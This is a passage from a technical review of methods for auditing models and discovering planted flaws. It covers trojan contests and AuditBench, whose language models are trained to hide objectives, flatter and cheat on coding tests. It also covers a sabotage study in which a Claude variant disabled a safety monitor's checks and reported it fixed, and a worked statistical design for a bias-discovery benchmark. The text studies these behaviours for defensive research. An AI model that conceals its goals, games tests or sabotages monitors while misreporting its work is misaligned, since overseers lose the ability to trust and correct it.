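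These people only interpreted pictures that the tools had produced, and the eight options made this easier, since a blurry shape with prongs is enough to choose "fork" from a list. The follow-up contest was closer to a real audit. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that entrants could use any means to find the secret triggers of four more trojans in the same network: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Five entries made 15 correct guesses out of 20, and two of them found all four triggers.

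One of the two, TextCAVs, turns words into concept vectors and ranks them by how much more sensitive the trojaned network is to them than an ordinary ImageNet network is. The other, an image generator, also used a comparison with clean models. This was sensible because the entrants had clean models available, but an analyst who suspects a flaw in a real model seldom has a clean version of it. The entrants could also have guessed some of the answers. The four object triggers already published were a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut, so anyone who tried other things from a dining table would soon have reached the spoon, which all five entries found. Nothing suggests that the entrants worked this way, but the contest's design didn't rule it out.

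Casper and colleagues also warn that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so they may be easier to find than natural flaws.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

In the best-known audit of a language model, in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in how its answers were scored and not to reveal this objective. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four human teams found the objective. This showed that such an audit can work, but with only four teams, the 95 percent interval for the success rate runs from about 30 to 95 percent. The same people also cannot repeat the audit once they know the answer.

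Researchers at the AI company Anthropic therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that one agent, which holds hundreds of test conversations in parallel, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Another agent, which investigates more freely, succeeded 13 percent of the time in an auditing game, according to an unofficial summary of that work. The tasks were different, so these figures don't show which agent is better.

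AuditBench provides many more models, 56 in total. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. The behaviours include always flattering the user, being sceptical of laws that regulate AI, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They trained each behaviour in four ways, using either examples of it or documents describing it, followed by lighter or heavier training not to admit to it.

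The searcher was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write 25,000 tokens per investigation and then submit up to ten predictions. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. These are some of the results:

| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
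| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Prefilling fixes the first words of the model's answer. User sampling makes the model write the user's side of a conversation, and text completion makes it continue plain text. The helper is a second language model that writes up to 100 different prompts at a time for these techniques. Petri is a separate program that holds test conversations with a model and summarises them. Honesty steering, the only white-box tool in the table, shifts the model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers.

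### Did explanation tools improve the audits?

The other white-box tools were closer to the explanation methods in earlier sections. One used sparse autoencoders to list active features, and another used activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in words. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had lighter concealment training, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On those that had learned from examples, the tools made almost no difference. With heavier concealment training, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average.

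Sheshadri and colleagues report one case in which the autoencoder helped the agent considerably. For the document-trained model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The features it listed were about AI governance and criticism of governments, which led the agent to ask about policy. However, this was one of the 12 models on which the researchers had tuned their tools, including the filter for the autoencoder's features. Black-box prefilling with a helper did better, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs.

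In other cases, the tool supplied good evidence and the agent misread it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The autoencoder listed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for a desire to please. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Colin and colleagues found something similar with human participants. Heatmaps that scored well on faithfulness often did not help people predict a model's output.

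An audit may also fail because the model doesn't reliably show its hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that all 56 models show their behaviour more than the untrained model does. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test to 13 AuditBench models, requiring each to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an untrained Qwen3-14B. Only 7 passed. The comparison with Qwen suggests that the 13 models came from AuditBench's second set, which has the same behaviours in that smaller model, so the result doesn't directly undermine the success rates for Llama. But it shows why proof of use matters as much here as it did for the yellow square on the stop signs.

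The models can also have unintended flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models ended answers with an invented user reply, and traced this to an error in the training data. They corrected the error, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments, so figures from earlier versions of the paper may differ.

### Counting false alarms

AuditBench has no clean models among its 56, and it counts a run as a success if one of ten predictions is right, so a searcher can submit nine false discoveries without penalty. Liu and Yang avoided this problem in their audit of models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They trained eight clean models on data from a large clinical trial and made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a group of patients, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary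 value of a variable such as blood pressure.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, audited each of the 32 models three times through a tool that returned only predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96 percent. The three runs on the same model always agreed, however, so they added no independent evidence. For $m$ runs per model with correlation $\rho$, the effective number of runs is

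$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{72}{1 + 2 \times 1} = 24$$

With 24 runs, the 95 percent interval is 80 to 99 percent.

The auditor was much worse at leaving out minor or imaginary problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 655, or 60 percent, failed the test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Of these failures, 412 described a real problem that was smaller than the test required, and 79 described one that existed for at least 5 percent of patients but not on average. The remaining 164, or 15 percent of all the reports checked, described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. The 15 percent figure is fairer to the auditor, but they chose its thresholds after seeing the results.

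The auditor listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. The first item passed the test in only 6 of these runs, and in 11 the researchers could not find it in the model at all. The first item is therefore not reliable on its own, even though it was the planted flaw in 68 of the 69 successful runs on flawed models.

Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary script to look for the flaws, and it found all 24. The script had an advantage, because they knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it and gave it a list of established risk factors. But the auditor's prompt also named the three kinds of flaw. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can find flaws when told what kinds to look for, but not what it would find without that hint.

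### What an audit shares with a meta-explanation

An auditor and an analyst using SpRAy both have to turn many observations into one claim about a model's behaviour. The analyst works from heatmaps and may conclude that "this classifier uses a copyright tag", while the auditor works mostly from answers to questions. Both can collect good evidence and then make a claim that doesn't reflect it.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one of them disabled the monitor's checks and reported that it was fixed. The saboteurs were not trained to evade an audit. Two benign versions served as controls, and a researcher who didn't know which was which had two hours to classify all five. An automated agent had already produced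 about 2,100 test conversations, with scores and summaries.

The researcher classified all five models correctly, which random guessing would achieve about once in 32 attempts. The agent's overall reports and average scores revealed only one of the three sabotaging models. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but this information didn't reach the overall reports. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

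Averages hide rare behaviour. Suppose a model sabotages its work in 10 of 1,000 conversations, and these score 9 for misconduct while the rest score 2. The average rises only from 2 to 2.07. If the benign models behave somewhat erratically, as they did here, nobody will notice the difference. A rare Clever Hans strategy can go unnoticed in a majority cluster in much the same way.

Blind audits also differ from meta-explanation in ways that matter to anyone borrowing their design. An auditor can follow up a clue with a new question, while SpRAy analyses a fixed collection of heatmaps, and the intervention test comes later. An audit's answer is usually a sentence about one planted behaviour, whereas a meta-explanation should cover all of a model's main strategies and indicate how many predictions each one affects. A perfect audit score is therefore weak evidence that a method can produce a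 complete meta-explanation.

Liu and Yang came closer to a complete description when they also asked the auditor for a formula that imitates each model. The auditor's formulas accounted for 97.6 percent of the variation in the models' outputs, compared with 95.9 percent for an analyst's simpler formula. But the auditor's formulas had a median of 128 terms, so a person could hardly work out a model's strategy from them.

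### From "the team found it" to "the tool works"

Audits also combine several tools with the searcher's own skill, so a success doesn't show which of them was responsible. In the sabotage audit, for example, the researcher identified three saboteurs, while the agent's overall report identified one from the same conversations. The researcher normally does this job for Anthropic, and a less experienced person might have stopped at the averages.

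The budget can be just as misleading. In AuditBench, text completion raised success from about 35 to 58 percent once a helper model wrote the prompts. But the 25,000-token limit doesn't include what the tools return. One large call to the helper runs 100 prompts with answers of up to 128 tokens each, so the agent can get up to 12,800 tokens of answers from a single request. None of the 13 sets of tools gives ordinary chat the same help, so part of the improvement may come from asking more questions rather than from text completion.

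Repeated attempts can also inflate a result. If an agent had a 35.5 percent chance with every model, at least one of four independent runs would succeed with a probability of

$$1 - 0.645^4 \approx 0.83$$

If instead it always succeeded on 35.5 percent of the models and never on the others, four runs would succeed on no more models than one run would. Liu and Yang's perfectly consistent runs resemble this second case. An audit that reports only "found" or "not found" after an unstated number of attempts doesn't show which case applies.

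An agent could also succeed by guessing what experimenters tend to plant. Without ever contacting the model, it could submit a fixed list of ten typical worries about AI. If the list covered 5 of AuditBench's 14 behaviours, it would succeed on 36 percent of the models, about the same as the real agent's 35.5 percent with ordinary chat. The real agent didn't have to guess every behaviour, since some, such as flattery, are visible in ordinary answers. Still, a control agent without access to the model would show how much of the real agent's success comes from examining the model. The helper model in the three best sets of tools was also told in its instructions that the planted behaviour relates to general worries about AI safety.

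Measuring uplift controls for most of this, provided that both groups of searchers have equal skill, the same budget and the same hints. *Would this change your answer?* says it is unclear whether such results apply to flaws that nobody planted, and notes that results can vary a lot with how experimenters trained the model. In AuditBench, for example, tools that helped with one kind of model with a planted flaw were useless or harmful with another. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their narrowly trained models may be easier to audit than models whose flaws emerge more diffusely.

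A failed audit doesn't prove that a tool is useless, because the agent may not have used it. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the AuditBench agent never used it. If a tool raised success by 30 percentage points whenever an agent used it, but agents used it in only a third of their runs, the measured uplift would be 10 points. That is the right figure for anyone deploying that agent with that tool, but it underestimates what a more capable auditor could do with the same evidence.

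## A shared benchmark worked through with numbers

On a shared benchmark, every discovery method would examine the same models under the same rules. Researchers have already used or proposed most parts of such a benchmark, chiefly planted biases and blind audits. Suppose an organiser trains 40 image classifiers, 30 with a planted bias and 10 without, and keeps the answers secret. The results below for methods A and B are invented.

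### Thirty biased models and ten clean ones

Each biased model has one planted cue, and the cues differ in four ways:

- visibility, from a bright patch to a slight blur;
- location, from a fixed corner to the whole picture;
- frequency, from 5 to 50 percent of the pictures in the class;
- overlap with the true feature, from a mark beside the object to a property of the object itself, such as its size.

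With three levels for each property there would be 81 combinations, more than 30 models can cover. The organiser can still estimate the effect of each property by choosing its level at random, independently of the others. If all the faint cues were also rare, nobody could tell which property made a method miss them. Plumb and colleagues chose levels this way in SpotCheck, their framework for testing methods that look for blind spots.

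Choosing biases at random is not enough, because models do not learn every cue. When Plumb and colleagues moved from synthetic pictures to photographs from the COCO collection, only 65 of 90 models learned all their intended blind spots. The failures also followed a pattern. Narrow blind spots such as "elephants with people" made up 54 percent of those that took hold when a model was meant to have one, but only 40 percent when it was meant to have three. Delzer and Bender expect a similar problem with complex cues, which are harder for a network to exploit. If an organiser simply drops the failed models, mostly biases that are easy to learn will remain, so the failures need to be replaced within each category. At the COCO success rate, producing 30 usable models would take about 42 attempts.

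The organiser also needs a rule for accepting a model. For example, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* accepted an AuditBench model only if it showed the behaviour in more than half of the trials and the lower end of the 95 percent interval for its difference from a control model exceeded 20 percentage points. For pictures, the trials could add the cue to 200 pictures from other classes. This rule excludes weak biases, which makes the benchmark easier than real life.

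A biased model should otherwise be ordinary. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that researchers who plant behaviours in language models should check that the model shows the behaviour, that it has kept its general abilities, and that its outputs and activations look natural. They compare two models that showed the same planted quirk 71 percent of the time, one of which was so damaged that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, produced quirk-related words more often for the undamaged model. Across 19 models, the tool's success correlated at 0.76 with the model's score on a general knowledge test. A benchmark full of damaged models would probably understate how well the logit lens works.

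To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues average the weights of the altered model, $W_t$, with those of the original, $W_0$:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_t$$

A smaller $q$ brings the model closer to the original and weakens the planted behaviour. An organiser might vary $q$ to make several versions of one bias, from strong to barely present.

Five of the ten clean models are trained on pictures without a planted cue. The other five are trained on pictures in which the cue is equally common in every class, so it does not help predict the class. *SpurBreast* (2025) is a precedent for clean controls in medical imaging. It provides two sets of breast scans with misleading correlations, one involving the scanner's magnetic field strength, and a third set without them.

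### One form for every answer

For each model, a team submits up to five claims in order of confidence, or an empty list if it finds nothing. A claim consists of one sentence, a confidence between 0 and 1, and the pictures it covers, which the team selects from a fixed pool. This format combines SpotCheck's ordered list of at most ten groups of pictures with the ten written predictions that Sheshadri and colleagues ask for in AuditBench. Teams whose methods produce keywords or concept vectors have to find the matching pictures themselves, and their matching errors count against them. This is harder on them than on teams whose methods produce clusters, but it puts all the results in the same units.

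The organiser has to decide in advance how to match claims to biases. *GH-ESD* (2025), which introduces a method for finding groups of errors, points out that reported groups may split a true group or merge several, so recall depends on the matching rule. Suppose 100 pictures in the pool have a watermark. One claim covers 50 pictures, 45 of them with the watermark, and another covers 40 different pictures, 36 of them with the watermark. The claims cover 45 and 36 percent of the watermarked pictures separately, and 81 percent together.

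SpotCheck counts a claim as belonging to a bias if at least 80 percent of the claim's pictures have the cue. It counts the bias as covered if the claims that belong to it together contain at least 80 percent of the pictures with the cue. Both watermark claims belong to the watermark bias, and together they cover it. A claim that mixed two cues half and half would belong to neither bias. Plumb and colleagues found that merging cues in this way explained much of the failure of the methods they tested.

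Many studies instead use Precision@10, which covers only the ten highest-ranked pictures in a group. A method can get a perfect score if those ten belong to the true group, even if few of the other pictures in a group of 500 do. *CB-SLICE* (2026) therefore adds a measure of the share of the whole matched group that belongs to the true group.

In the illustration, a method finds a bias if at least one claim with 20 or more pictures belongs to it. This is separate from covering the bias. The minimum of 20 pictures makes success by luck unlikely. If half the pictures in the pool had the cue, at least 80 percent of 20 randomly drawn pictures would have it about 0.6 percent of the time, so a list of five such random claims would find the bias about 3 percent of the time.

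Analysts' time also needs a limit, say half an hour per model. An analyst cannot examine the same model with both methods, because they may already know the answer when they start the second. Three analysts could rotate through two methods and a baseline, so that each analyst sees every model once and uses each method about equally often. Each analyst would need 20 hours for the 40 models.

### Testing every claim

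Once the teams have submitted their claims, the organiser tests each one by intervening on pictures that nobody has seen yet. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that make scientific discoveries, similarly proposes releasing validation data for its future tasks only after a system has recorded its claim and the criteria for judging it.

New pictures matter because a method may have chosen its examples for being extreme. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is right on 90 percent of pictures of "zebras with people". If a method returned only the other 10 percent, the model would seem to always fail on such pictures.

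Suppose the claim is that lettering at the lower edge makes a model predict "horse". The organiser adds lettering to 200 pictures of other classes, and the prediction switches to "horse" in 130. With a grey patch of the same size instead, it switches in 20. The difference is 55 percentage points, so the claim passes if the organiser uses the 20-point margin again. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note that editing a natural picture can create artefacts, and the grey patch controls for these.

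The margin also limits how many false claims pass by chance. If a team made the maximum of 200 claims and all were false, about 10 would pass a test that required only significance at the 5 percent level.

### Why 24 out of 30 does not beat 20 out of 30

Method A finds 24 of the 30 planted biases, or 80 percent, and method B finds 20, or 67 percent. If a method succeeds on a share $\hat p$ of $n$ models, the Wilson interval contains every true success rate $p$ that is close enough to $\hat p$ to satisfy

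$$\lvert \hat p - p\rvert \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent. It runs from 63 to 90 percent for A and from 49 to 81 percent for B.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated benchmarks with known true success rates. The textbook 95 percent interval was too narrow, and even with 100 questions it contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. The Wilson interval performed well with as few as three questions.

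Two methods can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap somewhat, so an interval for the difference between A and B is a better test than checking for overlap. If the two results came from separate sets of models, a standard method based on the Wilson limits would put A's advantage between −9 and 34 percentage points, so B could be the better method. The result still favours A somewhat, with a probability of about 87 percent that A's true rate is higher if all success rates are treated as equally likely beforehand.

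But A and B examined the same models, so this calculation wastes information. Both methods may find a bright yellow square and both may miss a slight blur, and neither case helps to choose between them. Only the models on which they disagree do. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for yes-or-no results, uses just those. If only A found the bias in $b$ models and only B found it in $c$, and the methods were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. For $b > c$, the exact two-sided p-value is

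$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac12\right)^{b+c}$$

The totals of 24 and 20 do not determine $b$ and $c$. They fix only the difference, which is 4:

| Only A found it | Only B found it | Both found it | Neither found it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 6 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 3 | 17 | 3 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 6 | 14 | 0 | 0.45 |

A paper that reports only the totals therefore omits what a reader needs to run the right test. Here the omission doesn't affect the verdict, because even the split most favourable to A misses the usual 0.05 threshold. To reach it, A would have needed at least six disagreements, all in its favour. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for paired results, which also requires the result for each model.

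A larger benchmark could show whether A is the better method. If the methods disagreed on a third of the models and A won seven of every ten disagreements, about 150 biased models would give an 80 percent chance of a significant result. A leaderboard of ten methods would need even more models, because it would compare 45 pairs of methods, and about two of those pairs could differ significantly by chance.

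More pictures per model would not help much. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) examines a real benchmark with the same weakness. Its test set has only 24 independent tissue slides, however many pixels each contains, and the competing methods' F1 scores differ in the second decimal place. The paper therefore resamples whole slides with replacement 20,000 times and recalculates F1 each time. For discovery methods, the organiser should resample whole models. Bowyer and colleagues found that resampling also gives intervals that are too narrow for small samples, so the resulting intervals may still understate the uncertainty.

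### False alarms that reverse the choice

On the ten clean models, A makes at least one claim that fails its intervention test in 7 cases, and B in 1. The Wilson intervals are 40 to 89 percent and 2 to 40 percent. The paired test again depends on how the cases overlap, which the totals don't show. If B's one false alarm was on a model where A also raised one, all six disagreements count against A, and $p$ is 0.03. If it was on a different model, the disagreements split seven to one against A, and $p$ is 0.07.

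Ten clean models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate precisely, even if the method raises no false alarms on them. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) warns that the textbook confidence interval shrinks to a single point when a count is zero, as if the result were certain. The 95 percent Wilson interval avoids this, and for 0 false alarms in 10 models it runs from 0 to 28 percent.

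Suppose a company has 1,000 models, and 100 of them are biased. At the rates measured, A would find 80 of the biases and raise false alarms about 630 clean models. B would find 67 and raise 90. Each additional bias that A finds costs about 40 additional false alarms. In general, if finding a bias is worth $V$, checking a false alarm costs $C$, and a share $\pi$ of the models is biased, A is the better choice only if

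$$\frac{V}{C} > \frac{0.7-0.1}{0.80-0.67}\times\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \approx 4.5\times\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

The right-hand side is about 40 if one model in ten is biased, and 4.5 if one in two is. A company with many low-stakes models would choose B, even though A found more biases. A hospital with a few diagnostic models might still choose A.

The comparison may also depend on where each team set its threshold. Vitry and colleagues, for example, flag every concept with a bias score above 0.55, although no concept in their unbiased Colored MNIST models scored above 0.7. They note that a higher threshold would mean fewer false alarms but more missed biases. Suppose A finds 20 biases and raises one false alarm when its claims below a confidence of 0.7 are removed. Its results then match B's, so the apparent difference between the methods came only from their thresholds. The organiser can check this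 because every claim comes with a confidence.

SpotCheck's false discovery rate would not measure all of this. Plumb and colleagues exclude settings where a method found no real blind spot, because it is unclear how many of its reported blind spots to count. Every model they used also had at least one blind spot, so the figures do not show what a method reports when there is none to find.

### A baseline that never looks at the model

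A shared benchmark needs a baseline to show whether heatmaps add anything. The organiser could cluster the raw pictures, without attributions, and give an analyst the same half hour per model to inspect the clusters. The baseline should also get fair settings. *CB-SLICE*, for example, selects the number of clusters for a k-means baseline in the same way as for several more elaborate methods.

Suppose the baseline, which ignores the model, finds 17 of the 30 biases. A's 24 then looks less impressive, and B's 20 is hardly better than the baseline. This could easily happen if many of the planted cues are conspicuous. For example, anyone who sorts the pictures can see a watermark that appears on a fifth of them.

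The clean models provide a fairer comparison. Five of them have pictures containing a cue that the model ignores. Clustering those pictures reveals the cue just as it would for a biased model, so the analyst wrongly reports it. If that happens all five times, the baseline has 5 false alarms and B has 1. B's real advantage would then be recognising which visible cues a model does not use. Ten clean models would provide only weak evidence of this, because $p$ would be 0.125 even if all four disagreements favoured B.

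In *Evaluate with the Inverse*, Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne propose another baseline for single heatmaps. They take each heatmap's score and subtract the score of the same heatmap with its feature ranking reversed, so an average heatmap ends up near zero. On two small datasets with nine or ten features, they could score every possible ranking. Subtracting the score of one reversed heatmap preserved the true order of explanations about as well as subtracting the average score of six random ones. Clusters have no obvious reverse, but an organiser could shuffle the heatmaps among the pictures before clustering. Any bias an analyst still found could not come from the match between heatmap and picture.

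### Crediting a bias that nobody planted

If a network has learned a shortcut that the organiser overlooked, a method that reports it would seem wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this problem with AuditBench, whose models may still have odd behaviours from their original training.

The intervention tests largely solve the problem. Suppose A made claims about nine of the ten clean models, and every claim about two of them passed the tests. Those two models were not clean after all, so only the other seven count as false alarms. The organiser should report confirmed extra biases separately and leave them out of the 24, because nobody knows how many more exist. Otherwise a method could make up for missing the planted biases by listing minor ones.

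SpotCheck avoids the problem by using synthetic models with few failures besides the planted ones. These models were about 99 percent accurate on validation pictures outside the planted blind spots and almost always wrong inside them. This approach doesn't work for shortcuts in general, because a model that relies on an unplanted shortcut may still be right every time.

### Tuning to familiar artefacts

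Once a benchmark matters to researchers, they will adapt their methods to it. SpotCheck guards against this by reserving 20 settings for tuning. AuditBench tuned its tools on 12 of its 56 models, but its overall success rates include those 12. Both benchmarks are also public, so later teams can study the test cases.

The organiser could publish a practice set, keep the 40 test models secret until the contest, and replace them after every round. Old and new results would come from different models, so the best earlier methods would have to be rerun on each new set for comparison. Even a secret set has limits. *TruthInsightBench* claims only "protocol-level blindness", because its rules can keep the answers out of a system's workspace but cannot rule out that the underlying language model saw related papers in training.

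Half of the hidden biases should be of kinds that do not appear in the practice set, because new models with the same watermarks would not be enough. Suppose A finds 14 of 15 familiar biases and 10 of 15 unfamiliar ones, while B finds 10 of 15 in both groups. A then beats B only on the familiar biases, which suggests that A was tuned to them. B's equal results make it less likely that the unfamiliar biases were simply harder to find.

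Methods can also exploit traces of the training process. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested language models with implanted false facts and found that asking a model about surprising beliefs could help expose the implanted facts, because the training documents had described them as surprising. This approach would not help find a false belief the model picked up in some other way.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) examined the influence of training more broadly. They built 61 small language models with seven training techniques. How easily tools could detect a planted behaviour depended strongly on the technique, the behaviour and the model, even after the researchers adjusted for how strongly each model showed the behaviour. The more realistic techniques often produced models that were harder to interpret. An organiser should therefore plant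 each kind of bias in several ways, for instance by training some networks on altered pictures from the start and adding the bias to others at the end of training.

### From planted biases to natural ones

A good method for planted biases may be a poor one for natural biases. Plumb and colleagues provide some evidence on a smaller step, from planted blind spots in synthetic pictures to planted ones in photographs. These are the average shares of blind spots that four methods found:

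| Method | Synthetic pictures | COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 |

All four methods did much worse on photographs, even though the researchers had lowered both matching thresholds from 80 to 50 percent. Spotlight and Domino also swapped places in the ranking. Plumb and colleagues attribute the swap partly to Domino's use of CLIP, which was probably trained on images more like the photographs. The general patterns carried over, including the drop in performance when a model had more blind spots. So a benchmark with planted biases may be better at showing what makes a bias hard to find than at predicting which method will perform best elsewhere.

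PlaneSpot, the best method in both columns, is Plumb and colleagues' own. It is also simple. It clusters a two-dimensional map of the model's internal representation together with the model's confidence. Its success is another reason to include simple baselines.

The benchmark could have a second track with natural biases. The organiser would take 20 ordinary models, collect every team's claims about them, and test each claim by intervention. Suppose 24 different claims pass, of which A made 15 and B made 12. Their relative recall is then 0.63 and 0.50. If the models really had 40 biases, true recall would be 0.38 for A and 0.30 for B, so A would still be ahead. This track can therefore compare methods, but it cannot show how many biases all the teams missed.

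*DEXTER* (2025) uses a different kind of natural answer key. For each class, people have labelled five strongly activated units of a trained network as "core" if the feature is meaningfully connected to the class, or "spurious" if the connection is incidental. These labels record whether people judge a feature to be legitimate, which no intervention can establish. But somebody would still have to test how much the model's output depends on each unit.

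### Separate results for separate uses

People want different things from a meta-explanation. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know that a bias exists. The readers of a report need a description they can understand, and an engineer who wants to retrain the model needs to know which pictures contain the cue. The organiser can test the description by giving only the sentence to a person who has never seen the model and asking them to sort 20 new pictures into those with the cue and those without. The description passes if they get at least 17 right. With invented figures, the full results might be:

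| Result | Method A | Method B | Raw pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biases found, of 30 | 24 | 20 | 17 |
| Biases described well enough, of 30 | 14 | 18 | 12 |
| Biases whose pictures the claims cover, of 30 | 9 | 16 | 11 |
| Clean models with a false alarm, of 10 | 7 | 1 | 5 |

A finds the most biases, but the engineer should choose B. A single score would hide this, and its designer could decide the winner by choosing the weights. Weighting the first three rows equally gives A 52 percent and B 60 percent. If finding biases counts for 80 percent of the score and the other two rows for 10 percent each, A leads 72 to 65.

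### How the design compares with published ones

Dembinsky and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the evaluation of explanations lacked standardised protocols. SpotCheck and AuditBench, one older than that review and one newer, already contain many of the parts:

| Part | Illustration | SpotCheck | AuditBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with known flaws | 30 | 100, with 1 to 3 blind spots each | 56, with 1 behaviour each |
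| Clean models | 10 | None | None |
| Answer | Up to 5 claims with pictures | Up to 10 groups of pictures | 10 written predictions |
| Searcher's budget | Half an hour of a person's time | No person involved | 25,000 tokens for an AI agent |
| True but unplanted flaws | Credited after intervention | Largely ruled out by accuracy checks | Not credited |
| Comparison without the tool | Clustering raw pictures | None | Agent with ordinary chat only |

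Wang and colleagues' three criteria apply to the models rather than the contest, so any of these designs could use them. Wang and colleagues list AuditBench among the projects that measured only whether the planted behaviour appears, but Sheshadri and colleagues also report checking for unintended behaviours and for a loss of the ability to follow instructions.

Human time would be the most expensive part of this benchmark. Analysing 150 biased and 50 clean models with two methods and a baseline would take 300 hours, not counting the time needed to edit pictures for intervention tests. Automation makes many more analyses possible, as in AuditBench, where 56 models, 13 sets of tools and 16 repetitions give 11,648 investigations. But an AI agent may misread a cluster that a person would understand at once, or the reverse, so the organiser would still need people to examine a random sample of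 the same models.
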